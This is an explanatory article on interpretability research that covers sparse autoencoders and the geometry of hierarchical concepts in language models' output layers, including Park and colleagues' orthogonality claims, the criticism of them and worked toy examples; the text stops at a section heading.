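# Recovering hierarchies and relations among a language model's concepts

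## What a list of concepts leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to explain how the network produces its outputs. When researchers apply it to language models, they usually get a list of thousands or millions of directions in the model's internal state, each labeled with a concept. One direction goes with the Golden Gate Bridge, another with security flaws in code, and another with flattery. A list like this, with no stated links between its entries, is a *feature inventory*.

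Someone who knows about whales can recognise one, but also knows that whales are mammals, that they have flippers, and that anything true of all mammals is therefore true of whales. A model's *ontology* consists of the concepts it distinguishes and the relations among them. Researchers disagree on whether a good inventory of concepts already captures the ontology or whether the relations need separate work. This matters to anyone auditing a model, since an inventory with entries for "deception" and "white lie" leaves open whether the model treats a white lie as a kind of deception.

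### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector called an *activation*, made up of several thousand numbers, for each token. A *concept* is a property or category that inputs can share, such as "animal" or "being part of Asia". A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly they take the concept to be present.

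The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Its best-known evidence comes from word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to a male noun gives roughly its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all of a network's features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, since several models arrange the days of the week in a circle and others place numbers on a spiral. The weak version is still viable, but evidence that one concept is a direction does not show that another is, and results depend heavily on the test. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogy questions and less than 30%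 on a larger one.

An activation usually extends along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a layer's activation for the Matterhorn may project strongly onto directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid, peak and perhaps the Matterhorn itself. A list of those five labels does not show that the Matterhorn is a peak, or that tallness is a property of peaks rather than a kind of peak.

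Finding directions by hand requires knowing which concepts to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) avoids this. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. For an activation x, the SAE computes a strength fᵢ(x) for each dictionary entry i: it multiplies x by a learned set of weights, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum,

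x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … ,

where dᵢ is the direction belonging to entry i and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most strengths to zero. Each entry is a *latent*. (Many papers call latents "features", but a latent may or may not match a concept.) The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million latents. In each of the three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and these few accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

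Training an SAE produces directions without names, so researchers have to label them afterward. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) collected the 16 passages that most strongly activated each of 36,864 latents from an SAE for the small open model SmolLM2, then had another language model write a short description of what each latent's passages shared. The result is a typical feature inventory. Analysts mostly browse such inventories one latent at a time or search them for a concept they already have in mind, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler know of no principled way to survey a whole inventory.

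### Kinds of relation

*Hypernymy* is the "is a kind of" relation between words, as between owl and bird. The more general concept is the *parent* and the more specific one is the *child*. Whatever is true of everything in the parent category is also true of everything in the child category, so a fact about all mammals is true of all whales. The part-whole relation doesn't work this way, since a flipper is part of a whale and a whale is a mammal, but a flipper is not a mammal.

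In a tree, each concept has at most one parent. A *directed acyclic graph*, a network of one-way arrows that never loop back to their start, allows several, so "whale" can sit under both "mammal" and "sea animal". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, choose the graph over the tree for this reason. They also define a parent more broadly than a hypernym, requiring that the child's presence typically implies the parent's, so "tennis racket" can sit under "tennis" even though a racket is not a kind of tennis. A "hierarchy" in the SAE literature can therefore be looser than a taxonomy.

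Researchers usually check hypernymy against *WordNet*, a hand-built database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups synonyms into about 120,000 sets and links the sets by hypernymy, part-whole and other relations. Princeton no longer develops it, but a community-run successor, Open English Wordnet (2025), published its latest edition on 31 December 2025. Open English Wordnet defines a cetacean as a large aquatic carnivorous mammal and gives whales and dolphins as examples. ConceptNet's *aquatic mammal* entry, which draws on WordNet data, lists "cetacean" as a child, "placental" as a parent and "flipper" as a part.

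WordNet is an imperfect standard. It handles concrete things better than emotions, and its hierarchy contains hundreds of basic inconsistencies. It also reflects choices that a model doesn't have to share. For example, a model that put whales under "mammal" and, separately, under "sea animal" would differ from WordNet's chain of categories without being wrong.

### Two models that disagree about whales

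Suppose an SAE finds features for whale, fish, mammal and sea animal in each of two models, but the models differ in one link between these concepts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | whale, fish, mammal, sea animal | whale, fish, mammal, sea animal |
| Parents of "whale" | mammal, sea animal | fish, sea animal |
| Does a whale have gills? | No | Yes |
| Does a whale nurse its young? | Yes | No |
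| A new law bans the sale of all fish. Does it cover whale meat? | No | Yes |

The two models have the same list of concepts but draw different inferences from them. The last row is the most informative because it is about a law that did not exist when Model B's training ended, so Model B could not have memorised the answer. Training text repeats the facts about gills and milk so often that Model B could have memorised the right answers to those questions even with "whale" in the wrong place in its hierarchy.

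Organizing the labels would not reveal the difference. Marcílio-Jr and Eler, for instance, arrange their inventory into a browsable map with coarse and fine levels, but they build it from the wording of the descriptions alone, so two models with the same descriptions would get the same map. An SAE also gives a direction for each latent and a record of when each latent is active. Model B's "fish" latent, for example, would presumably be active on many passages about whales. Researchers disagree about how much of the ontology they can recover from these directions and activation records.

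### Decoded, used, found

A claim that a model "represents" the link between whale and mammal can mean several things, and people often mistake evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

Saying that a model represents a relation between concepts can mean that the relation is *decodable*: a simple classifier, called a probe, can recover it from activations. Probing results depend on how the experimenter frames the question. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that sorted the stones into black and white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The first probes missed information about the board that was present in the activations because they used different categories from the model's. The essay *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* warns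 of the opposite mistake, in which a powerful enough probe picks up structure that exists in the data but that the model cannot use.

Testing whether the model uses the relation requires an *intervention*, which means changing an activation and observing whether the output changes as predicted. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that was active on code that adds numbers. They forced it to five times its normal maximum while Claude read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and Claude gave the answer 3. The equivalent for whales would be to push an activation from "mammal" towards "fish" and check whether the answers about gills, milk and the new law all change together. Decoding a relation well does not guarantee that intervening on it will work. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting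 a behaviour was not the best one for controlling it.

Finally, tools differ in whether they can find a relation without being told what to look for. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, modelled the activations of several language models as combinations of words with the grammatical roles of subject, verb and object, and captured over 60% of the variance. They supplied the three roles by hand and used sentences of one fixed pattern so that they could study how a model encodes structure without also having to discover which concepts were present. This design suits their purpose, but an auditor looking for an unexpected relation has no such list of roles to start from. A tool's failure to find something is also weak evidence that it is absent. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only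 about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

### Can the links be read off the inventory?

On one view, the relations among concepts can be recovered from a good enough inventory, because related concepts have related directions. Templeton and colleagues found that the latents nearest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out. They concluded that distance between directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space". Larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also split general latents into more specific ones. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest SAE corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest.

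In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from the activations of Llama models and compared them with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on the same scales. The smaller the angle between two axes, the more closely people's ratings on the two scales were correlated. When they pushed a word along one axis, the model's ratings of it on other axes also shifted, in proportion to how closely the axes aligned. The angles therefore matter to the model's behaviour, but they show only association. "Beautiful" and "soft" go together without either being a kind of the other, and the angle from whale to mammal is the same as the angle from mammal to whale, so a single angle doesn't show which concept is the parent.

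*Co-activation*, when two latents are active on the same input, can supply the missing direction. If "mammal" is active nearly every time "whale" is, but "whale" is active on only a small share of mammal passages, then "mammal" is the likelier parent. In Model B, the same count would make "fish" the likelier parent. *CFM* (2026), a paper on a vision model, builds a whole graph in a similar way. It computes a weighted conditional probability for each pair of concepts from how they occur together in image patches, and draws an arrow wherever that probability is at least 0.75. The result is usually a directed acyclic graph in which some concepts have several parents. The researchers set the threshold by judgement, choosing the lowest value that kept out spurious children when they inspected the results.

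The opposing view is that relations are further facts about the model and must be recovered separately. Co-activation picks up much that is not hierarchy. Text about whales is nearly always about the sea, so a co-activation count might list "whale" under "sea", which Open English Wordnet would not do because a whale is not a kind of sea. Cao and Thai (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that the rule "the child is active only when the parent is" often pairs concepts with unrelated meanings. The rule can also miss true pairs because of *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over its role. Geometric accounts of hierarchy have drawn a similar objection. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, tie hierarchy to a specific arrangement of directions, but *Intricacies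 of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this arrangement appears practically everywhere, even where it should not.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* describes a thought experiment in which a colleague receives a perfect description of every feature and of when it is active, then builds a copy of the activation space with the directions placed at random. The copy would match every description, but a model could do less with it because the days of the week would no longer lie in order on their circle. Giving the colleague the SAE's directions as well would fix the copy, but those directions are a huge table of numbers that nobody understands. A later reviewer of the paper replies that a full set of correlations between features would be nearly equivalent to the directions and would include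 all the interesting parts. Both can be right. The numbers may well contain the relation between whale and mammal, but someone still has to work out which pattern in them means "is a kind of".

The first view has a more serious problem with relations that hold only in the passage at hand. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scene with a duck perched on a capybara. If the activation is only the duck direction plus the capybara direction, a scene with the capybara on top gives the same sum. The same latents are active at the same strengths, so neither angles nor co-activation can separate the two scenes. Zhang and McCoy make the same point with the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1, which contain the same three numbers. A list could include a separate entry for each combination of number and position. But the sequences in their experiments have six positions and twenty possible numbers, so the list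 would need 120 entries, and nothing in it would connect the six entries for the number 2.

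## How subtypes and supertypes are laid out in the output layer

You can't tell from a single angle which of two concepts is the parent, so Park and colleagues also use length. They represent each concept as a vector with a definite length. The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it, so the child's vector is always longer than the parent's. They derive this layout from an assumption about how a model's output should change when someone changes a single concept, and then look for it in two small open models, Google's Gemma-2B and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B.

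### How the output layer scores tokens

A language model ends by scoring every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Its output layer holds a fixed *unembedding vector* γ(y) for each token y. The token's score, or *logit*, is the dot product of γ(y) with λ, the last layer's activation at the end of the text. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

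P(y) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

The denominator is the same for every token, so the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores:

log [P(dog) / P(lizard)] = λ · (γ(dog) − γ(lizard)).

Most of the account follows from the fact that adding a vector v to the activation shifts these log-odds by v · (γ(dog) − γ(lizard)), whatever the text was.

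### Changing one concept at a time

Park and colleagues pair each concept with the set of tokens it applies to. The set for "mammal" includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept falls under another if all of its tokens are also in the other's set.

They then set a strict condition for a vector to represent "animal". Adding any positive amount of it to the activation must make animal words more likely without affecting any concept that can vary independently of "animal", such as whether the output is in English or French. It must also not change the relative probabilities of different kinds of animal. If adding the vector made mammals more likely relative to birds, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

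### Choosing the coordinates

Whether two unembedding vectors are at right angles depends on the choice of coordinates, and the model's output probabilities don't determine that choice. For example, two tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we double the first entry of every unembedding vector and halve the first entry of every activation, every dot product stays the same, so the model's output doesn't change. But the two vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart. Subtracting one fixed vector from all the unembedding vectors can also change the angles without changing the probabilities, because it changes every token's score by the same amount.

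Park and colleagues use this freedom to choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as male–female and English–French, have vectors at right angles. The dot product in these coordinates is the *causal inner product*. In these coordinates, the direction that a researcher adds to an activation to make "queen" more likely relative to "king" is also the same as the direction from the unembedding vector of "king" to that of "queen", though the two would otherwise differ.

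They estimate the right coordinates by *whitening* the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ),

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. After this step the vectors have equal variance in all directions and no correlations. The step matters in practice. When Park and colleagues subtracted the mean but skipped the whitening, the right angles between parents and children disappeared. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a similar result for dictionaries trained on unembedding vectors, which contained no meaningful latents unless the researchers whitened the vectors first.

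### Why a concept's vector has a length

Suppose a vector for "animal" meets the strict condition. Adding it cannot change the odds between "dog" and "lizard", so it must have the same dot product with g(dog) and g(lizard). The same is true for any two animal words, and for any two non-animal words. The dot product must be higher for animal words than for non-animal words, because adding the vector has to make animal words more likely. With a suitable choice of origin, the dot product for non-animal words is 0.

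So far the vector is only a direction, because a vector twice as long would meet the condition just as well. But if a vector of length 1 in that direction has a dot product of b with every animal word, then stretching it to length b gives a dot product of b², which is also its new squared length. Park and colleagues adopt this length as the standard one. The result is the magnitude rule:

v(animal) · g(y) = |v(animal)|² if y is an animal word, and 0 if it is not.

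Under this rule, "cat" and "dog" are animals to exactly the same degree. Park and colleagues expect a trained model to follow the rule only approximately, with the values for animal words clustering around |v(animal)|² and those for other words around 0, tightly enough to keep the two groups separate.

### From the magnitude rule to right angles

Let **a** be the animal vector and **m** the mammal vector. By the magnitude rule, g(dog) and g(lizard) have the same dot product with **a**, so g(dog) − g(lizard) has a dot product of 0 with **a**. The same holds for any two animal words.

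Now consider **m** − **a**. Its dot product is |**m**|² − |**a**|² with a mammal, −|**a**|² with any other animal and 0 with everything else. Adding it to an activation therefore shifts the odds from other animals towards mammals, which makes it the vector for "mammal rather than some other animal". In the causal coordinates, the direction that steers a contrast is also the direction that separates its tokens, so **m** − **a** is a combination of differences between animal words. Each of those differences has a dot product of 0 with **a**, and so

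**a** · (**m** − **a**) = 0.

The magnitude rule would not be enough without the causal coordinates. If "dog" is at (1, 1) and "lizard" is at (1, −2), then **a** = (1, 0) and **m** = (1.2, 0.6) both satisfy the magnitude rule exactly, but **a** · (**m** − **a**) is 0.2, so **a** and **m** − **a** are not orthogonal.

The right angle gives |**m**|² = |**a**|² + |**m** − **a**|² by Pythagoras's theorem, so the child's vector **m** is longer than the parent's vector **a**. Three more relations follow.

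| At right angles | Meaning |
|---|---|
| animal, and bird − mammal | Making animals more likely doesn't affect the choice between bird and mammal |
| animal − plant, and bird − mammal | Moving from plants to animals doesn't affect that choice either |
| animal − organism, and mammal − animal | Each step down the hierarchy is at right angles to the step before it |

A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, becomes a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape with one concept vector at each corner. If the values exclude one another and the model can give them any combination of probabilities, the shape is a line segment for two values, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. Three values need a triangle because, if they lay on a single line, no movement along it could make one value more likely without changing the odds between the other two. Moving towards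 one corner of a triangle, at right angles to the opposite side, can do this. The whole hierarchy is a set of such shapes, with the shape for the kinds of animal at right angles to the segment joining "plant" and "animal".

### A toy case

This four-dimensional example satisfies all of these rules. The concept vectors are animal (1, 0, 0, 0), mammal (1, 1, 0, 0) and dog (1, 1, 1, 0). The token vectors are "dog" (1, 1, 1, 0), "cat" (1, 1, −2, 0), "lizard" (1, −1, 0, 0) and "car" (0, 0, 0, 1). The table gives the dot product of each concept vector with each token vector.

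| Concept vector | Squared length | "dog" | "cat" | "lizard" | "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mammal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every member of a concept has a score equal to the squared length of the concept's vector, and every non-member scores 0. "Car" must be on its own in the fourth dimension because at (0, 0, 1, 0) it would score 1 on the dog vector, a third of what a dog scores.

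The right angles can be checked with dot products. Mammal minus animal is (0, 1, 0, 0), and its dot product with animal is 0. Dog minus mammal is (0, 0, 1, 0), and its dot products with mammal and with mammal minus animal are both 0.

Now suppose all four tokens start equally likely, at 25% each. Adding the animal vector raises the scores of the three animals by 1 and leaves the car's score unchanged. Each animal's probability rises to about 30% and the car's falls to about 11%, but the odds among the animals don't change, as the strict condition requires.

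Adding mammal minus animal raises the scores of "dog" and "cat" by 1, lowers the score of "lizard" by 1 and leaves the score of "car" unchanged. But the car's probability still falls, from 25% to about 15%, because the probabilities must add up to 1. So a step meant only to change the kind of animal also makes the output more likely to be an animal. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a follow-up that shares three authors with the original paper, point out that constant differences between logits do not guarantee constant probabilities. In one of their examples from Gemma-3-4B, they added a fixed vector to push a sentence towards third-person verbs, and a good deal of probability shifted to the unrelated word "to" along the way. They conclude that flat geometry cannot fully capture how meaning is arranged in this space, and propose a curved path that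 disturbs other concepts less. The original account is therefore safest as a claim about the odds between pairs of words.

### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA

To test the account at scale, Park and colleagues took concepts from WordNet and collected all the words that fall under each one. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept only the concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

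They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates two groups. The variant starts from the average of the member words and gives less weight to directions in which they differ, so that members such as "dog" and "cat" have similar dot products with the vector. The members' average projection onto the resulting direction sets the vector's length. A plain average of the member words also worked, but the scores varied more from word to word.

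To test the magnitude rule, the researchers fitted each vector on 70% of a concept's words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each dot product by the vector's squared length, so the rule predicts 1 for members and 0 for non-members. Held-out members scored close to 1 for most concepts, and random words scored close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, held-out members also scored about 0, so the result depends on which word has which vector. This is good evidence that category membership can be decoded from the output layer, but weaker evidence about fine distinctions, because random words from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens will seldom include near misses, such as the name of a bird scored against the mammal vector.

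The test for right angles was the cosine between each parent's vector and the child-minus-parent vector, where 0 means a right angle. The cosines were close to 0, but far from 0 when a randomly chosen concept replaced the parent. Shuffling the unembedding vectors did not remove the right angles, because the child's words are all among the parent's words. For example, six random vectors of length 1 in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. If the parent is the average of all six and the child is the average of the first three, the parent's squared length and its dot product with the child are both about 1/6. The parent is therefore nearly at right angles to child minus parent, even though the six vectors are unrelated.

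To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's. The real vectors were still at right angles, but the shuffled ones had cosines of around −0.2, which is far from zero for vectors with 2,048 entries.

They also intervened by adding a parent contrast to the activation. The table gives the average change in log-odds that resulted, plus or minus one standard deviation.

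| Contrast added | Change in the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages fit the theory well. The odds of an animal word over a plant word rose about 170-fold, while the odds between mammal and reptile words hardly changed. Individual word pairs fit less closely, since a shift of one standard deviation in the mammal–reptile row changes the odds more than threefold. The test is also less independent than it looks. The change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every text and can be calculated without running the model. The researchers also fitted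 the added vectors on the full word lists, with no words held out.

Finally, they compared the cosine between every pair of concept vectors with the distance between the two concepts in WordNet. Concepts that are close in WordNet, including siblings such as "bird" and "mammal", had similar vectors. Shuffling kept the similarity between parents and children, again because of the shared words, but removed the similarity between siblings, so the sibling result is more informative. It is better read as a fact about Gemma than as a consequence of the theorem. Park and colleagues say that their theory predicts it, because "bird" and "mammal" both contain the animal vector. But in the toy case, a reptile vector at (1, −1, 0, 0) obeys every rule and has a cosine of 0 with mammal, because the parts that differ cancel the part they share.

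The results for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B were much the same. WordNet's categories under "animal" include unfamiliar ones such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", so for their illustrations the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write word lists for more familiar groups and checked them by hand. When a concept had several parents, they used only one in the tests for right angles. They did not check whether the layout holds for more than one parent at once, as it would have to for a whale, which is both a mammal and a sea animal.

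### What the method can reach

An auditor could use the magnitude rule to test the two models that disagree about whales. The auditor would fit vectors for "mammal" and "fish" from word lists that omit "whale", then score the token "whale" on each vector. In Model A it should score near 1 on "mammal" and near 0 on "fish", and in Model B the scores should be reversed. Because the auditor has to supply the word lists, the method can only check links that someone already suspects.

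It also covers only concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, a baseball player whose name takes more than one token and so has no unembedding vector of its own. The same is true of a concept like "white lie".

The method is also limited to the last layer, because whitening the unembedding vectors gives suitable coordinates only there. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of the earlier layers as an open question. Unembedding vectors are fixed when training ends, so they are the same for every input. They show how the model's output vocabulary is arranged, but a model could have "whale" in the right place and still reason badly about whales in a given passage.

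Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, raises the more basic objection that defining a concept by its members leaves out what they have in common. Xiong instead defines a concept by its attributes. Each attribute is a direction with a threshold, and a concept is the region of space where all of its thresholds are met. "Bird" might require flying, feathers and laying eggs, and "eagle" adds hunting. An extra requirement can only shrink the region, so the eagle region lies inside the bird region. On this view, a hierarchy consists of nested regions, and one concept falls under another because it requires all of the other's attributes.

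### Spaces built to hold trees

Other researchers have designed spaces specifically to store hierarchies. The number of nodes in a tree multiplies at every level, but in ordinary flat space the circumference of a circle grows only in proportion to its radius, so the lower branches run out of room. In hyperbolic space, which has constant negative curvature, circumference grows exponentially with radius, which is fast enough to fit the tree.

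Nickel and Kiela (2017), in *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, placed WordNet's nouns inside a ball with this geometry, where the distance between points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²))).

Near the edge of the ball, the terms in the denominator approach 0, so distances become very large. General words can sit near the centre, fairly close to everything, while specific words spread out around the edge. Nickel and Kiela measured how well distance alone recovered WordNet's links, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With five dimensions, their embedding scored 0.82 and a flat embedding scored 0.02. The flat embedding scored 0.17 with 200 dimensions.

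Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Meaning*, got a perfect score with three dimensions by using the geometry of special relativity, in which one event can influence another only if light has time to travel between them. They placed the nouns at random in space, then, for each pair such as "a beagle is a dog", moved "beagle" later in time until "dog" lay in its past. A word's parent is the nearest word in its past, measured by the relativistic interval. This gave the right chain of parents for about 90% of words, and a repair step fixed the rest. The final embedding represents 82,115 nouns without error, but it includes only one chain of parents for each, while about a quarter of these nouns have more than one in WordNet.

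Both teams trained their embeddings on WordNet's own links, so their scores measure how much hierarchy a space can hold and are no evidence about what a language model has learned. Gemma and LLaMA learned by predicting text, and Park and colleagues found no sign of hyperbolic geometry in them. A model can still get a hierarchical layout from text without learning a hierarchy as such. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive an approximate version of the layout from how often words appear near each other.

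## Whether that layout shows a hierarchy the model has learned

Right angles between parents and children can appear without any learned hierarchy, as they did when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors. One group of researchers argues that whitening and a large number of dimensions would produce this layout for any categories. Another group attributes the layout to how often words appear near each other in text.

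### Right angles for nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code, with the same settings, on word lists that should not produce this geometry. One set of lists, from ChatGPT, sorted emotion words into groups such as joy and sadness. They expected the vectors for these opposites to point in roughly opposite directions, but their plots seemed to show right angles. Another set had five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. These categories also gave right angles, and their vectors formed the corners of a polytope, as those for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" do. When they replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones, the animal lists still gave right angles and a polytope.

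Their explanation starts from the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors with n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.022, and most random pairs are within 3 degrees of a right angle.

Whitening has a similar effect because it removes correlations between the coordinates. If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, whitening could make practically all the token vectors perpendicular to each other. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues expect most pairs to be nearly perpendicular.

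Polytopes are even easier to produce. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in a high-dimensional space almost never do. Golechha and colleagues conclude that both results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

### Six tokens and an invented category

They illustrate the argument with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes". They then divide the bleggs into three kinds with one token each, so that a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". These categories are meaningless, and no model has learned them.

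Golechha and colleagues use the sum a + b + c as the blegg vector and a as the lant vector. With these vectors the first relation in the orthogonality theorem fails, because

blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2.

The sum breaks the magnitude rule, which requires every blegg to score the squared length of the blegg vector. The squared length of the sum is 3, but each blegg scores only 1. Dividing by 3 fixes this. The vector (a + b + c)/3 has a squared length of 1/3, every blegg scores 1/3 and every rube scores 0. The relation then holds:

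blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The other relations hold too. For example, blegg · (lant − nant) is also 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. So their conclusion is right once the vector has the right length, and an invented hierarchy can satisfy the theorem exactly.

### What a wrong parent shows

When Park and colleagues ran their random-parent test, the cosine moved far from 0. They took this as a sign that the right angles were "not merely a byproduct of the high-dimensional geometry".

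The same test can be run on the invented categories by putting "lant" under "rube". With the rube vector (d + e + f)/3,

rube · (lant − rube) = 0 − 1/3 = −1/3.

The rube vector has length 1/√3 and lant − rube has length 2/√3, so the cosine is −0.5. The invented hierarchy also passes the random-parent test, because its true parent gives a cosine of 0 and its wrong parent gives one far from 0.

In fact, the size of the word lists is enough to fix the result. If all token vectors are perpendicular and each concept's vector is the average of its tokens, a child with n tokens and an unrelated parent with m tokens give a cosine of

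−√(n / (n + m)).

Two lists of 50 words give −0.71, and a child with 50 words under a wrong parent with 450 gives −0.32. A random-parent baseline therefore shows that the true parent's word list contains the child's and the random parent's does not, but it can't show that the model learned either category. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion by pointing out that a random vector is nearly perpendicular to "mammal", so the contrast mostly reflects the random vector's nonzero length.

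### Why the split lists are a better test

The separate 70% samples, which removed the right angles only for the shuffled vectors, are harder to dismiss.

The perpendicular-token model explains why the shuffled cosines fell to around −0.2. A parent vector fitted on 70% of its words gives those words a score equal to its squared length and the other 30% a score of 0. On average, 70% of the words in the child's sample are also in the parent's, so the child's average score is only 70% of what the right angle requires. If the child has between a third and a half of the parent's words, the cosine is between −0.19 and −0.24, close to what Park and colleagues measured for the shuffled vectors.

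The real vectors stay at right angles only if the words missing from the parent's sample score about as high as the words in it. The held-out test of the magnitude rule measures this directly. So the split-sample result is good evidence, but mostly that a mammal vector fitted without "whale" still gives "whale" a high score, which Park and colleagues had already shown.

The invented categories fail this test. A blegg vector fitted on b and c gives a score of 0 to a, the same as to a rube, because only the label connects a to b and c.

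The polytopes also need to be tested on words that weren't used to fit the vectors. Park and colleagues fitted the vectors for their plots of polytopes and right angles on complete word lists, so the plots illustrate the theory but don't show that it extends to new words.

### Joy, sadness and the reply

Kiho Park, the original paper's lead author, replied to the criticism online. He agreed that the first version did not have enough baselines and pointed to the ones his team had since added, including the random parents and the split samples.

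Park also disputed the emotion result. The plot that seemed to show sadness at right angles to sadness minus joy used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, and contained no estimate of the joy vector. When he estimated the sadness and joy vectors from the critics' word lists, the cosine was 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness minus joy. Joy and sadness therefore don't satisfy the relation that holds between a parent and a child.

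This corrects the plot, but 0.68 is weak evidence of learned structure because any two perpendicular vectors of equal length would give 0.71. The 0.22 is more informative because it is about ten times the standard deviation for random vectors of this size, so it probably reflects something the two lists share. It is also positive, although the critics expected opposites to have a negative cosine. That expectation is doubtful for vectors that govern which word comes next. After "She was overcome with", both "joy" and "sadness" are more likely than "gravel", so the two words have a lot in common as candidates for the next word.

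Park replied that the theory predicts more about polytopes than a set of corners. It also predicts that the words of each category gather at that category's corner, and in practice they are only slightly scattered around it. But a vector can fit the words used to estimate it even when the category is nonsense, so the prediction has to be checked on words left out of the fit.

### The same pattern in averages

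Researchers still report the right angle as a finding. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 image models and 19 language models, representing each concept by the average of its members. At every layer, the difference between a child concept and its parent formed nearly a right angle with the parent. The differences for two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30 with each other.

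Averaging alone can produce both results. If a parent's vector is exactly the average of its children's vectors, the differences between the children and the parent add up to zero, whatever the vectors are. Their dot products with the parent therefore also average zero, and the differences point away from each other on average. With four children at equal distances from the parent, the average cosine between the differences is −1/3. A real parent's average need not match its children's this exactly, but these numbers still need a baseline with the same averages and no learned categories.

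Shang and colleagues have stronger evidence for a different claim, that different language models seem to learn similar arrangements of concepts. After rotating one model's space to match another's, they found that the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", pointed in nearly the same direction in both, with an average cosine of 0.91. For untrained networks, their measure of this agreement was near 0. The result isn't specific to the links between parent and child concepts.

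### A layout from word co-occurrence

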